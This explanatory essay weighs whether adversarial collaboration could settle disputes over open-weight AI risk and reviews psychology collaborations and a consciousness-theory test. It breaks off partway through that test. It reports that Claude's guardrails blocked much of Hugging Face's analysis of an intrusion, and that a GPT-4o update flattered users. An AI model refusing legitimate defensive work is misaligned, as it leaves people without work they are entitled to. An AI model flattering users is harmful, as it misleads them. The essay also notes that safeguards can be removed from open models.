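# Can adversarial collaboration settle expert disputes over the risk of open-weight AI models?

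## Open-weight models, marginal risk and adversarial collaboration

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight AI model, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces. Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have all released such models. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on their developers' servers, and people use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Experts disagree about how much publishing the weights of a very capable model adds to what people with bad intentions can already do. The main concerns are cyberattacks and biological weapons.

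Most of this argument takes place in open letters, essays and studies that one camp produces and the other criticizes. In adversarial collaboration, an alternative from psychology, researchers with opposing views design a study together and agree on what each possible result would mean before they see any data. Whether this could settle the dispute over open weights depends on what the two camps disagree about and what "settle" means.

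### What publishing the weights changes

A language model consists largely of a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets them, at great expense, and together they determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that fix how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. "Open source" in the strict sense requires information about the training data as well as the weights. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the standard definition requires. The missing information hardly matters for questions of misuse, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it.

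The developer of a closed model can withdraw a faulty version. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released a few months later and that users were downloading more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but no one could have recalled the copies already downloaded.

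The developer of an open-weight model also can't monitor how people use it. A company that runs a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for signs of misuse and close accounts, but nobody can do this when the model runs on thousands of private machines. As a result, nobody knows very much about what people do with open-weight models, so researchers can't settle the question simply by counting cases of actual misuse.

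Safeguards are easier to remove, too. Developers surround closed models with filters that block dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without them. Safeguards inside the model are harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues judge that enough effort will undo them in any model, so protective techniques can at best make removal burdensome. Thousands of text models with disabled safeguards already circulate.

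The benefits of open weights come from the same properties as the risks. Outside researchers could study DeepSeek's R1 closely because they had the weights, and a business that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its data to anyone else.

### Marginal risk

None of this yet shows that publishing a given model makes the world much more dangerous. That depends on the model's marginal risk, which is the expected harm if the developer releases the weights minus the expected harm if it does not, given what people can already use.

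Suppose criminals with access to a new model would carry out 50 serious cyberattacks a year (an invented figure). The model would be dangerous by any ordinary standard, but how many of those attacks its release would add depends on the comparator, meaning what the criminals would have used otherwise.

| Comparator | Attacks a year with the comparator | Attacks a year with the new model | Difference |
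|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| A safeguarded closed model | 26 | 50 | 24 |
| An older open-weight model | 47 | 50 | 3 |

All three subtractions are correct. If everyone already has the older open-weight model, then 3 is the marginal risk of this release, and the developer can fairly tell critics that withholding the weights would prevent few attacks. The 30 is closer to a measure of the risk that AI as a whole has added beyond web search. Two people may agree on every number in the table even though one cites the 30 against the release and the other cites the 3 in its defence.

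The small figure can mislead as well. If ten developers in succession each release a model that adds 3 attacks a year, each release looks nearly harmless, but the yearly total rises by 30. Counting attacks also leaves out how severe they are. If a release raises the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the marginal risk is 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths a year, and nobody could detect the change from a decade of observations.

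Researchers have made the mistake of leaving out the comparator altogether. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI research, an early MIT study looked at what people could learn about building bioweapons from a language model, but not at what they could have learned from the internet. The research organisation RAND and OpenAI then ran the comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with the internet alone. Those results are about early models, so they are weak evidence about current ones, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that there was no difference. But they do show how much a study's conclusion can depend on including a comparator.

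### The two sides in 2026

The argument intensified in July 2026. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and officials in Washington began to discuss restrictions on Chinese open models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter defending open weights in his first post on X. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, counted about 25 signatories that day, and Microsoft's page for the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 by 3 August.

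The signatories speak for the openness side, meaning people who think the added risk is small or that other considerations outweigh it. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers cannot control a model once it is released, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that prohibition is the wrong response, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models are not safe by default, since they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

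Another argument for openness has little to do with security. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an October report in MIT Technology Review, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told the magazine that the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. Seger also co-authored the paper by Casper and colleagues on how hard the risks of open models are to manage, so one can evidently hold both views.

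The cautious side thinks that releasing the most capable weights adds serious misuse risk. Its best-known spokesman is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a major cyberattack risk from the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3. Opponents had accused the company of wanting a ban. Amodei replied in a statement on its website on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated one, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thinks that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

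Amodei does maintain that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones, because guardrails are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor and release is permanent. He wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He accepts much of the letter, including its points about access, competition and customers' control, but not its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it at least as likely that attackers would benefit more. He fears, for example, that a capable model might let someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while the defence would take years.

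He ranks misuse as his secondary concern. His primary concern is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States, and he considers it irrelevant to that risk whether anyone publishes weights. So even a perfect study of marginal risk would not change his main worry.

Both camps have money at stake. Closed-model companies stand to gain from scrutiny of their open competitors, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture. Nvidia, on the other side, sells the chips that people use to run the models they download. A company's signature on the letter is also not a reliable guide to what it believes. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that OpenAI was warning policymakers about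 powerful open-weight models on 22 July and had signed the letter by 27 July. Any of these people may be sincere, but an outsider has good reason to want evidence that does not require trusting them.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Part of the dispute is empirical, so a study could in principle inform it. One such question is how far open models trail closed ones in capability. In September 2026, Mozilla put the lag at about four months. If that lag holds, people will be able to download models as capable as today's best closed ones in about four months. Supporters of open release can argue that one developer's restraint therefore makes little difference, while opponents can argue that the dangerous abilities closed developers now guard will soon be available without safeguards.

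The two sides also disagree about what currently holds attackers back. A model adds much risk only if it supplies something attackers lack. In CyberScoop's report on the letter, security experts warned that low-level criminals may be among the biggest beneficiaries, because until now they lacked the expertise or resources for serious attacks. If expertise is the main obstacle, a model that supplies it could greatly increase the number of competent attackers. A better model changes much less if the main obstacle is laboratory skill, getting away with the money, or a lack of people who want to carry out such attacks.

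Supporters of openness have a good example of how open models help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face's staff first used Claude to analyse the intrusion, but its guardrails treated analysing an exploit much like launching one and blocked a large part of the work. The staff finished the job with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) cites the episode as evidence that guardrails can themselves be a security problem. That seems right, but the episode doesn't show whether defenders gain more than attackers overall, and a closed developer could answer that vetted defenders should get a version with fewer restrictions. The balance may also differ between fields, because a software company can sometimes send out a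 fix within hours, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast.

Other disagreements would remain even if experts knew all the facts. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, writes on behalf of dissidents and journalists who cannot safely send their plans to a company's servers, where a government might obtain them. Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds open models, lists freedom as a motive in its own right in the lecture *Open Language Models*, and asks why anyone should get to control such a powerful technology. Both sides could agree that a certain release would cause 100 expected deaths a year and give a million people under authoritarian rule a private assistant, and still disagree about whether to publish the model.

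Where the burden of proof should lie also depends on values. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that powerful open models should be legal by default, with restrictions only where the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome remedy exists. Someone who gives more weight to the irreversibility of a release will want the evidence before the model is published. People with these two views can draw opposite conclusions from the same inconclusive study without either side making a mistake.

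Facts and values can't be perfectly separated here. Seger's argument, for example, includes the factual question of whether open weights disperse power or mostly help whoever owns the most chips. But the dispute has a factual core, and both camps have asked for tests of it. Amodei writes that whether open models pose an increased risk "is something that should emerge from testing". The signatories want rigorous evaluation and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". The two camps disagree about what should happen to the models in the meantime.

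### How an adversarial collaboration works

Suppose two teachers disagree about whether homework raises exam marks. Each could run her own study and find fault with the other's. In an adversarial collaboration, they choose the classes, the exam and the length of the trial together, and agree in writing beforehand that an average gain of five marks or more will count in favour of homework and a gain of less than two marks will count against it. The written agreement matters most because, once a result is in, an inventive person can nearly always think of a reason why it was the wrong test, and having agreed to the test makes that reason embarrassing to use.

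The test should address a crux, a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view of the main dispute. Suppose an expert opposes a release because she thinks it would turn amateurs into competent attackers. A crux for her is whether amateurs get much further with the model, not whether it saves time for professionals who could manage without it.

People can be wrong about their own cruxes, and conditional forecasts are one way to check. A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives to an event, assuming that another event happens or a study finds a particular result. Our expert might put the chance of a major AI-assisted attack within three years at 12% if a trial finds that the model helps amateurs greatly, and at 3% if it does not. She thinks the first result has a one-in-three chance, so her forecast today should be ⅓ × 12% + ⅔ × 3% = 6%. The trial is a crux for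 her because its result would either double that figure or halve it. If she had answered 7% and 6% instead, the result would barely change her forecast, even if she had said that her view depended on how much the model helps amateurs.

How far a result should move anyone depends on its likelihood ratio: how probable the result is on one hypothesis, divided by how probable it is on another. Say that the amateurs' success has a probability of 60% if the release adds serious risk and 20% if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3. To update, one multiplies the prior odds by the ratio:

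odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A cautious expert who began 80% sure that the release adds serious risk (odds of 4 to 1) moves to 12 to 1, or about 92%. An expert on the openness side who began at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) moves to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence and still disagree, even though this example assumes they accept the same ratio. If the second expert thinks amateurs would succeed equally often whether or not the release adds serious risk, his ratio is 1 and he should not move. The parties therefore need to discuss these probabilities before the test.

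### Three meanings of "settle"

In the most ambitious sense, settling a dispute means that the parties end with roughly the same probability. That is a lot to expect from a single study. In the example, its result would need a likelihood ratio of 16 to move the second expert from 20% to 80%, where the first expert started, and the same result would move the first expert to 98%.

A more modest meaning of "settle" is that the gap shrinks. In the example, it falls from 60 percentage points to about 49. That is progress, but evidence may not be the cause, since people who spend months together may also move closer out of politeness or fatigue. The parties' advance statements help to check this, because one can compare how far each party moved with how far they had said such a result would move them.

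Finally, outsiders may learn which side predicted better, even if neither expert changes their mind. This might be the most useful of the three for a legislator, but it is slow. Given their starting views, the cautious expert should have put the chance of the amateurs' success at 52% and her opponent at 28%. If the amateurs succeed, she has predicted better, but only by a ratio of less than 2. Five such results in her favour would raise the ratio to about 22 to 1 if the questions were independent, but predictions about a single model tend to be right or wrong together. A good record on trials with amateurs is also only indirect evidence about real attacks, since a forecaster can be right about what people manage in a trial and wrong about how many would attempt an attack.

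## Three collaborations in psychology: goal setting, probability errors, and income and happiness

Psychologists have run adversarial collaborations since the 1980s on questions much narrower than whether open-weight models are dangerous. Because the questions were narrow, readers can see exactly what the parties disagreed about, what they measured and how much anyone changed their mind.

### Taking part in setting a goal

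Miriam Erez and Gary Latham disagreed about whether people commit more firmly to a target they helped to choose than to one their manager announces. Erez's experiments suggested that they do, while Latham's found that participation made no substantial difference to commitment or performance. In *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists*, Latham, Erez and Locke (1988) set out to find why the results differed, with Edwin Locke as mediator.

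Latham and Erez reviewed each other's studies and then, with Locke present, listed every difference in their procedures that might explain the conflicting results. Christopher Castille counts five possible explanations in *It Was Science at Its Best*, a SIOP column for industrial and organizational psychologists. These included the tasks themselves. Latham thought that Erez's tasks, such as evaluating job descriptions, mattered less to participants than his own did, so participation could help more. Erez had groups of five or six people discuss the goal, while Latham's participants talked to a supervisor or an experimenter. Half of Erez's participants had already set their own goals before they received new ones, and may have felt misled. Erez also worked in Israel, a more collectivist society than the United States and Canada, where Latham worked.

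The remaining candidate was how the experimenters presented the goals, a detail that published articles often leave out. Latham's experimenters thanked people for coming and told them that the goal was difficult but attainable, while Erez's gave people only a score to reach and a time limit. The researchers called Latham's approach, which added some friendly persuasion to the assigned goal, "tell and sell".

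Latham and Erez planned two experiments, with two more in reserve, and ended up using all four. Each designed two, and research assistants ran them. Afterward, Latham and Erez agreed that a tell-and-sell goal works as well as one that people help to set, for both commitment and performance. Several of the other differences, including task importance and group discussion, had little or no effect. A few, such as telling people that they could reject a goal they disliked, changed commitment but not performance.

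So both sets of earlier results could be sound. Latham had compared participation with a well-presented order, and Erez with a curt one. As with marginal risk, much depended on the baseline. Neither researcher had to disown any data, which must have made agreement easier.

In an unusually frank article, Latham, Erez and Locke reported mistakes that their experimenters had made. Each also added a separate commentary, because they had not resolved everything. Latham called the work "science at its best". Erez thought the procedure mattered as much as the answer, since other people could copy it. Locke was struck by how many details can differ between researchers who believe they are studying the same thing.

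### How the method got its name

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, knew nothing of this when he coined the term "adversarial collaboration". His own interest began with experiments on perception that he ran with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. He describes them in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture he gave for the website Edge about forty years later. They disagreed about the role of attention. He would design an experiment, get her to agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and then get that result. Within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it fitted her theory after all. When she eventually designed a test of his view and the result went against him, he did the same.

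Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people seem to become cleverer when an unwelcome result arrives. His explanation is that we normally reason forwards, from a theory to its predictions. It is hard to find in advance the small extra assumption, not yet needed by anyone, that would let a theory survive such a result. It is easier to concede provisionally that the test is fair. Once the result is known, people can reason backwards from it and find the assumption much more easily.

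This is a serious problem for advance commitments, because the people Kahneman describes go back on them without embarrassment. They sincerely believe their only mistake was failing to notice that the experiment proved nothing.

Kahneman still preferred joint experiments to the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. In a 2003 passage quoted in American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals*, he called such exchanges "absurdly competitive and adversarial" and complained that hardly anyone in them admits an error. Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec had found that old people dwell more on what they failed to do than on what they did, which seemed to contradict his claim that people are more likely to regret actions. He answered that the old people's regret was wistful, not intense. The three ran an experiment together and found that they had all been wrong, because such regret is mostly wistful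 but can be intense. Kahneman wrote a protocol for this way of working and named it adversarial collaboration.

He and two colleagues presented it in 2001 as a new method. Locke then wrote to them about the 1988 article. That November, they apologised in an *Erratum* (2001) and conceded that the method, "though good, is not new".

### The Linda problem

The 2001 study concerned a famous error in reasoning. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had told people about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student, she studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

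Most people chose the second. That can't be right, because every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is also a bank teller. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The conjunction error is judging "A and B" to be more likely than "A". Kahneman and Tversky attributed it to representativeness, meaning that people judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of the category, and she resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

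The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such errors shrink or vanish when people are asked about frequencies, such as how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. He and Ralph Hertwig found that the error vanished when each person answered both questions. Kahneman and Tversky replied that seeing both questions gives people a strong hint. When they put the questions to separate groups, the error came back. The group asked about "bank tellers and active feminists" gave a higher average number than the group asked about "bank tellers".

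Hertwig suspected that the ambiguity of "and" was affecting people's answers. "We invited friends and colleagues to the party" means everyone who was either a friend or a colleague. People who read "bank tellers and active feminists" that way would be right to give a higher number than for "bank tellers". He tested this in Munich with groups of 30 students, who estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. The averages were 132 for "bank tellers", 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Of the students who saw the "and" version, 30% asked without prompting which meaning was intended.

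Hertwig and Kahneman then decided to work together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and the three reported their work in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They first had to find a phrase on which Hertwig's and Kahneman's predictions differed. Both men expected "who are" to remove the error, and Kahneman thought it practically told people which meaning to use. Hertwig then proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which no longer invites the "either" reading. He predicted that the error would disappear with this phrase, while Kahneman accepted the phrase but predicted that the error would remain.

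Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description, so the error could appear only as a difference between groups. The first experiment had about 108 people in each group, and each person also estimated the number of high school teachers as a filler question.

| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1: one filler | Experiment 2: no filler | Experiment 3: five fillers, ranked first |
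|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| With "and" | 39.9* | 30.4* | 26.4* |
| With "and are" | 40.2* | 21.8 | 22.8* |
| With "who are" | 34.6* | 23.1 | not tested |

*Significantly higher than the estimate for "bank tellers", so the group made the conjunction error.

The first experiment supported Kahneman on "and are", the phrase in dispute, which produced as large an error as plain "and". Both men had been wrong about "who are". Puzzlingly, a second story about a man called James, with "artists" and "Republicans" in place of feminists and bank tellers, produced no conjunction error with any phrase.

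They had agreed that each side could propose one more experiment. Hertwig suspected that the fillers were interfering and asked to remove them. In groups of about 96 people, the error persisted when the wording was "and" but disappeared when it was "and are" or "who are", as he had originally predicted. Kahneman thought that people reason more analytically when they judge a single item, whereas comparing several encourages them to judge by resemblance. He asked for five fillers, which people had to rank before giving any numbers. In groups of about 40, the error returned with "and are" for both Linda and James.

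So each man got the result he wanted from the experiment he had proposed. This fits Kahneman's belief, stated in his Edge lecture, that bias enters when researchers design a study, because intuition guides them towards experiments that will probably support their view. If either man had worked alone, he might well have published only the half of the table that favoured him.

They agreed that fillers make people compare, and that comparing makes the error more likely. In Munich, about a third of the students gave answers for the target and the filler that added up to 100%, which suggests they were comparing the two. In the first joint experiment, about two thirds did.

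They explained the rest of the table differently, in separate discussions. Hertwig pointed out that the fillers in the third experiment had hardly changed the estimate for "and are" (21.8 without them, 22.8 with them) but had lowered the estimate for "bank tellers" from 21.4 to 14.3. He took this to mean that an experimenter can make the error appear or disappear by choosing the fillers. He granted that the ambiguity of "and" mattered less in the first and third experiments than he had thought, but he thought it was too early to rule it out there. Kahneman held that those two experiments had conclusively refuted the ambiguity explanation. The result of the second was "a complete surprise" to him, and he explained it by saying that people think more carefully when they attend to a single item. He admitted that he had come up with this explanation after the fact, and suggested ways to test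 it. If he was right, for instance, distracting people slightly should bring the error back even without fillers.

Hertwig's arithmetic is correct, but the fillers may not account for the whole change between the second and third experiments, because the experiments also differed in other ways. The participants were Ohio State University students in the second and Berkeley students in the third, and the third added the ranking task.

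The three wrote that they had not agreed at the beginning "nor do they agree now". Judged by whether their beliefs converged, the collaboration failed, but Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that there are conditions in which people don't judge by representativeness. A replication later gave outsiders a little more evidence. According to FORRT's entry on *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* in its atlas of replications, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated and extended the study in 2021. They found the error with Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation, which favours Kahneman, but no error with James.

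### Kahneman's rules

The collaboration took a long time and was sometimes unpleasant. Kahneman recalls that he and Hertwig both wanted to win and did not entirely trust each other. Afterwards the three revised his original protocol and published eight suggestions, which in condensed form are:

1. Before writing a critique of someone's work, consider proposing joint research. If the differences are deep, ask a trusted colleague to be the arbiter, who coordinates the work, rules on disagreements and collects the data.
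2. Agree on a first study that tests both claims. Each side should look for results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and should say beforehand how it would interpret results that go against it. The arbiter writes this down.
3. If the parties dispute unpublished data, include a replication that both accept.
4. Accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one further experiment.
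5. Commit to a single article with everyone as an author. If serious disagreements remain, each side writes its own discussion, at a length fixed beforehand.
6. Give the arbiter control of the data, and the freedom to publish with one party if the other stops cooperating.
7. Work quickly and to agreed deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish, and warn the journal's editors that requests for major revisions may be impossible to meet.

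The list includes both steps the three took and steps they wished they had taken, and they say that following it would have improved their experience. For example, rule 2 includes written predictions partly because the parties had argued about exactly what they had committed themselves to.

Rule 4 is Kahneman's answer to the 15 IQ points. He doesn't expect anyone to accept an unwelcome first result, so each side gets one chance to test its excuse with another experiment. The dispute then ends, at least for that article. The rule worked well in the Linda study, where both excuses turned out to be partly true. The extra round was also cheap, because Ohio State paid the students in the second experiment only a dollar each. A further round with people in a biology laboratory would cost far more.

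The rules require participants to name results that would change their mind "at least to some extent", but not to state the probability they start from or the one they would move to. We therefore know that Kahneman and Hertwig each shifted a little, but not whether either shifted as much as he should have by his own standards. Conditional forecasts would supply the missing probabilities.

### Happiness and income

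In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. They used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup poll that asked Americans yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether they had felt happy, worried or sad for much of it. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such limit. His smartphone app asked people at random moments how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good", and collected about 1.7 million answers from 33,391 employed American adults. Average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with the same gain in happiness, whether from $50,000 to $100,000 or from $100,000 to $200,000. The line was just as steep above $80,000 as below.

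The collaboration behind *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) began with much more agreement than the Linda study did. Each side accepted the other's result as valid. They also agreed that asking people about the present moment was the best way to measure happiness, and that Killingsworth's continuous scale was more sensitive than Gallup's questions. They still needed to explain how both findings could be true.

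They guessed that the plateau belonged to an unhappy minority and looked for it in Killingsworth's data, where it should have appeared at around $100,000 after adjustment for inflation. To do this, they looked separately at people at different levels of happiness. This is like ranking everyone in an income band from least happy to happiest and picking the person 15% of the way up. Repeating this in every band shows how happiness changes with income for fairly unhappy people, and the same can be done for people in the middle or near the top. The table gives the slope of happiness against income below and above $100,000 for the lower part of the ranking.

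| Position in the queue, from the least happy | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15% | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35% | 1.26 | 1.21 |

At the 15th percentile of happiness, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and then almost stopped rising. By the 35th percentile, this slowdown had almost disappeared. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it, which nobody had expected.

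An invented example shows how the average can still follow a straight line. People are divided into three equal groups by happiness. Below $100,000, each doubling of income adds 1.5 points of happiness for the unhappy group, 1 for the middle group and 0.5 for the happy group. Above $100,000, it adds 0, 1 and 2 points. The average gain is 1 point in both ranges, even though the unhappy group stops gaining above $100,000. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, as is standard practice, so he missed the plateau in his own data.

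Kahneman and Deaton had made a different mistake, which was to measure happiness with questions that couldn't distinguish between degrees of it. In the Gallup data, people with high incomes already averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings, and someone who answers yes to every question about positive feelings can't score any higher if they become happier. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a dementia test that nearly all healthy people pass, which can show how severe someone's dementia is but can't rank healthy people by intelligence. The Gallup questions did work as a measure of unhappiness, and the plateau was real for unhappy people.

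Killingsworth told Penn Today that two findings that had seemed "utterly contradictory" came from data that were "amazingly consistent". Mellers said such work takes more self-discipline than the usual procedure and makes both parties more likely to see the limits of their claims. Of the three collaborations, this one came closest to settling its dispute in the strong sense, because the adversaries signed a single explanation that identified an error by each of them.

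The result has several limits. The effects are small: the median person with $250,000 is about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the median person with $15,000. The three collaborators formed their main hypothesis early, but they reanalysed data that one of them already had, and they say that the details took shape over many versions. This is a weaker test than a prediction about data nobody has seen. They also say they were lucky that the two datasets matched so closely. Deaton did not take part, and the article includes a note that readers should not assume he endorses it. The dispute also continued after the article, which was subtitled "A conflict resolved". Bennedsen (2024), in a paper also called *Income and emotional well-being*, presents evidence that well-being levels off at around $200,000 a year. Only about 9% of Killingsworth's participants reported incomes that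 high, so there is more room for dispute in that range.

The error Killingsworth found in his own analysis could easily recur in a test of open-weight models. A model might help most participants only a little but greatly help the few who already have some of the necessary skills, and an average over all participants would hide the benefit to those few.

### What the arbiters did

In 1988, Locke contributed mainly before the experiments began, by sitting in as Latham and Erez compared their procedures and helping them look for differences that mattered. Afterwards he wrote his own view of the results. Mellers had a more formal role in 2001, collecting the data for all three experiments because neither Kahneman nor Hertwig would have been comfortable leaving that to the other. In an interview titled *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman explained that friends can often do without an arbiter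 and write up their results "in two voices", but that when relations are tenser, someone else may need to run the experiment.

In 2023 Mellers was a facilitator. There were no new data to collect, and Killingsworth analysed the data from his own app, which departs from rule 6, under which the arbiter controls the data. This did no obvious harm between two people who accepted each other's findings, and anyone can check the analysis because the team put the person-level data online. It would not work between people who suspect each other's motives. Because money and reputations are at stake over open weights, the two camps in that dispute are closer to Kahneman and Hertwig in 2001, and would need an arbiter who holds the data.

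Arbiters also do much work that the articles don't mention. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 participants in 13 collaborations, three of whom had been arbiters. The arbiters described pausing meetings when tempers rose, moving the two sides into separate email threads to negotiate, and chasing busy people to meet deadlines. One avoided learning which experimental condition was which until she had analysed the data and written up the results, so that she could not favour anyone even by accident. Most participants reported little or no conflict, and the arbiters may be part of the reason. But nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied to the survey, so its results can't be used to estimate how often arbiters fail.

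Even a good arbiter can't make people change their minds. About a third of the people Isch and colleagues questioned said that beliefs had shifted, and none said that the results had favoured the other side more than their own. Kahneman came to expect this. In his lecture he mentions a set of large collaborations on theories of consciousness, in which neutral laboratories collect the data and the theorists sign a promise to take unwelcome results seriously. He predicted that the theorists would break the promise in good faith, with the help of their extra 15 IQ points.

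## Two theories of consciousness tested by their rivals

Kahneman's prediction about the consciousness collaborations has been right so far. The theorists on both sides kept their theories after results from the first collaboration went against them.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation began the series in 2018 to reduce the number of competing theories, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). In PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, the philosopher Tim Bayne says that he and a colleague listed 22 biological theories of consciousness in 2022, and that another author, using looser criteria, counted more than 200 in 2024. The first collaboration, by the Cogitate Consortium, took seven years and tested two of the most prominent theories against each other.

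### The two theories

Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France and his colleagues developed global neuronal workspace theory (workspace theory). On this view, specialised circuits process most information unconsciously. We become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suddenly amplifies the information and broadcasts it widely. Dehaene calls this moment ignition.

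Giulio Tononi of the University of Wisconsin developed integrated information theory (IIT), which holds that consciousness is a network's power to influence itself as a whole, beyond what its separate parts could do. A number called phi measures that power. Tononi's side thinks the network with the highest phi in humans lies mainly at the back of the brain, where connections are dense and grid-like.

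Phi and the workspace are both hard to test directly, so the two sides agreed to test where and when each side expects consciousness to show up in the brain instead.

### How the test worked

Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts led the consortium and took neither side. They worked out the predictions with Dehaene, Tononi and others. In *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues set out five predictions and two experiments that they hoped would provide "decisive evidence" for or against the theories. The registered plan also classed each possible result as a pass, a fail or a "challenge", meaning a negative result that the limits of the methods might explain.

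*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the first experiment, which tested three predictions on 256 people. The researchers scanned 120 of them with fMRI, which tracks blood flow and shows well where brain activity occurs but not exactly when. They recorded another 102 with MEG, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields and shows timing well but location less precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. Electrodes are precise about both location and timing, but doctors choose their positions to suit the patient's treatment rather than the experiment.

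All the participants watched a series of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked out for particular targets. In each block, two of the four categories were irrelevant to the task, which let the researchers separate brain activity that goes with seeing something from activity that goes with having to respond to it. The images were large and clear so that nobody could later blame a negative result on a weak stimulus.

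Two or three laboratories collected each type of data, and researchers with no stake in either theory did the analysis. The separation between the theories' representatives and the data collection wasn't quite complete. On a web page with the same title as the article, the Cogitate Consortium lists Melanie Boly, one of IIT's three representatives, as a leader of the Wisconsin site, which recorded data from some of the patients.

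For fMRI and MEG, the team developed its analysis on a third of the participants, registered the final version, and then ran it on the other two thirds. The team had too few patients with electrodes to do the same for them.

### What each side expected and what happened

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Best at the back; adding the prefrontal cortex does not help | In the prefrontal cortex as well |
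| What happens while an image stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | A burst in the prefrontal cortex when the image appears, and another when it disappears |
| Which areas synchronise? | Early visual areas with areas for faces or objects, for as long as the image lasts | The prefrontal cortex with areas for faces or objects, briefly |

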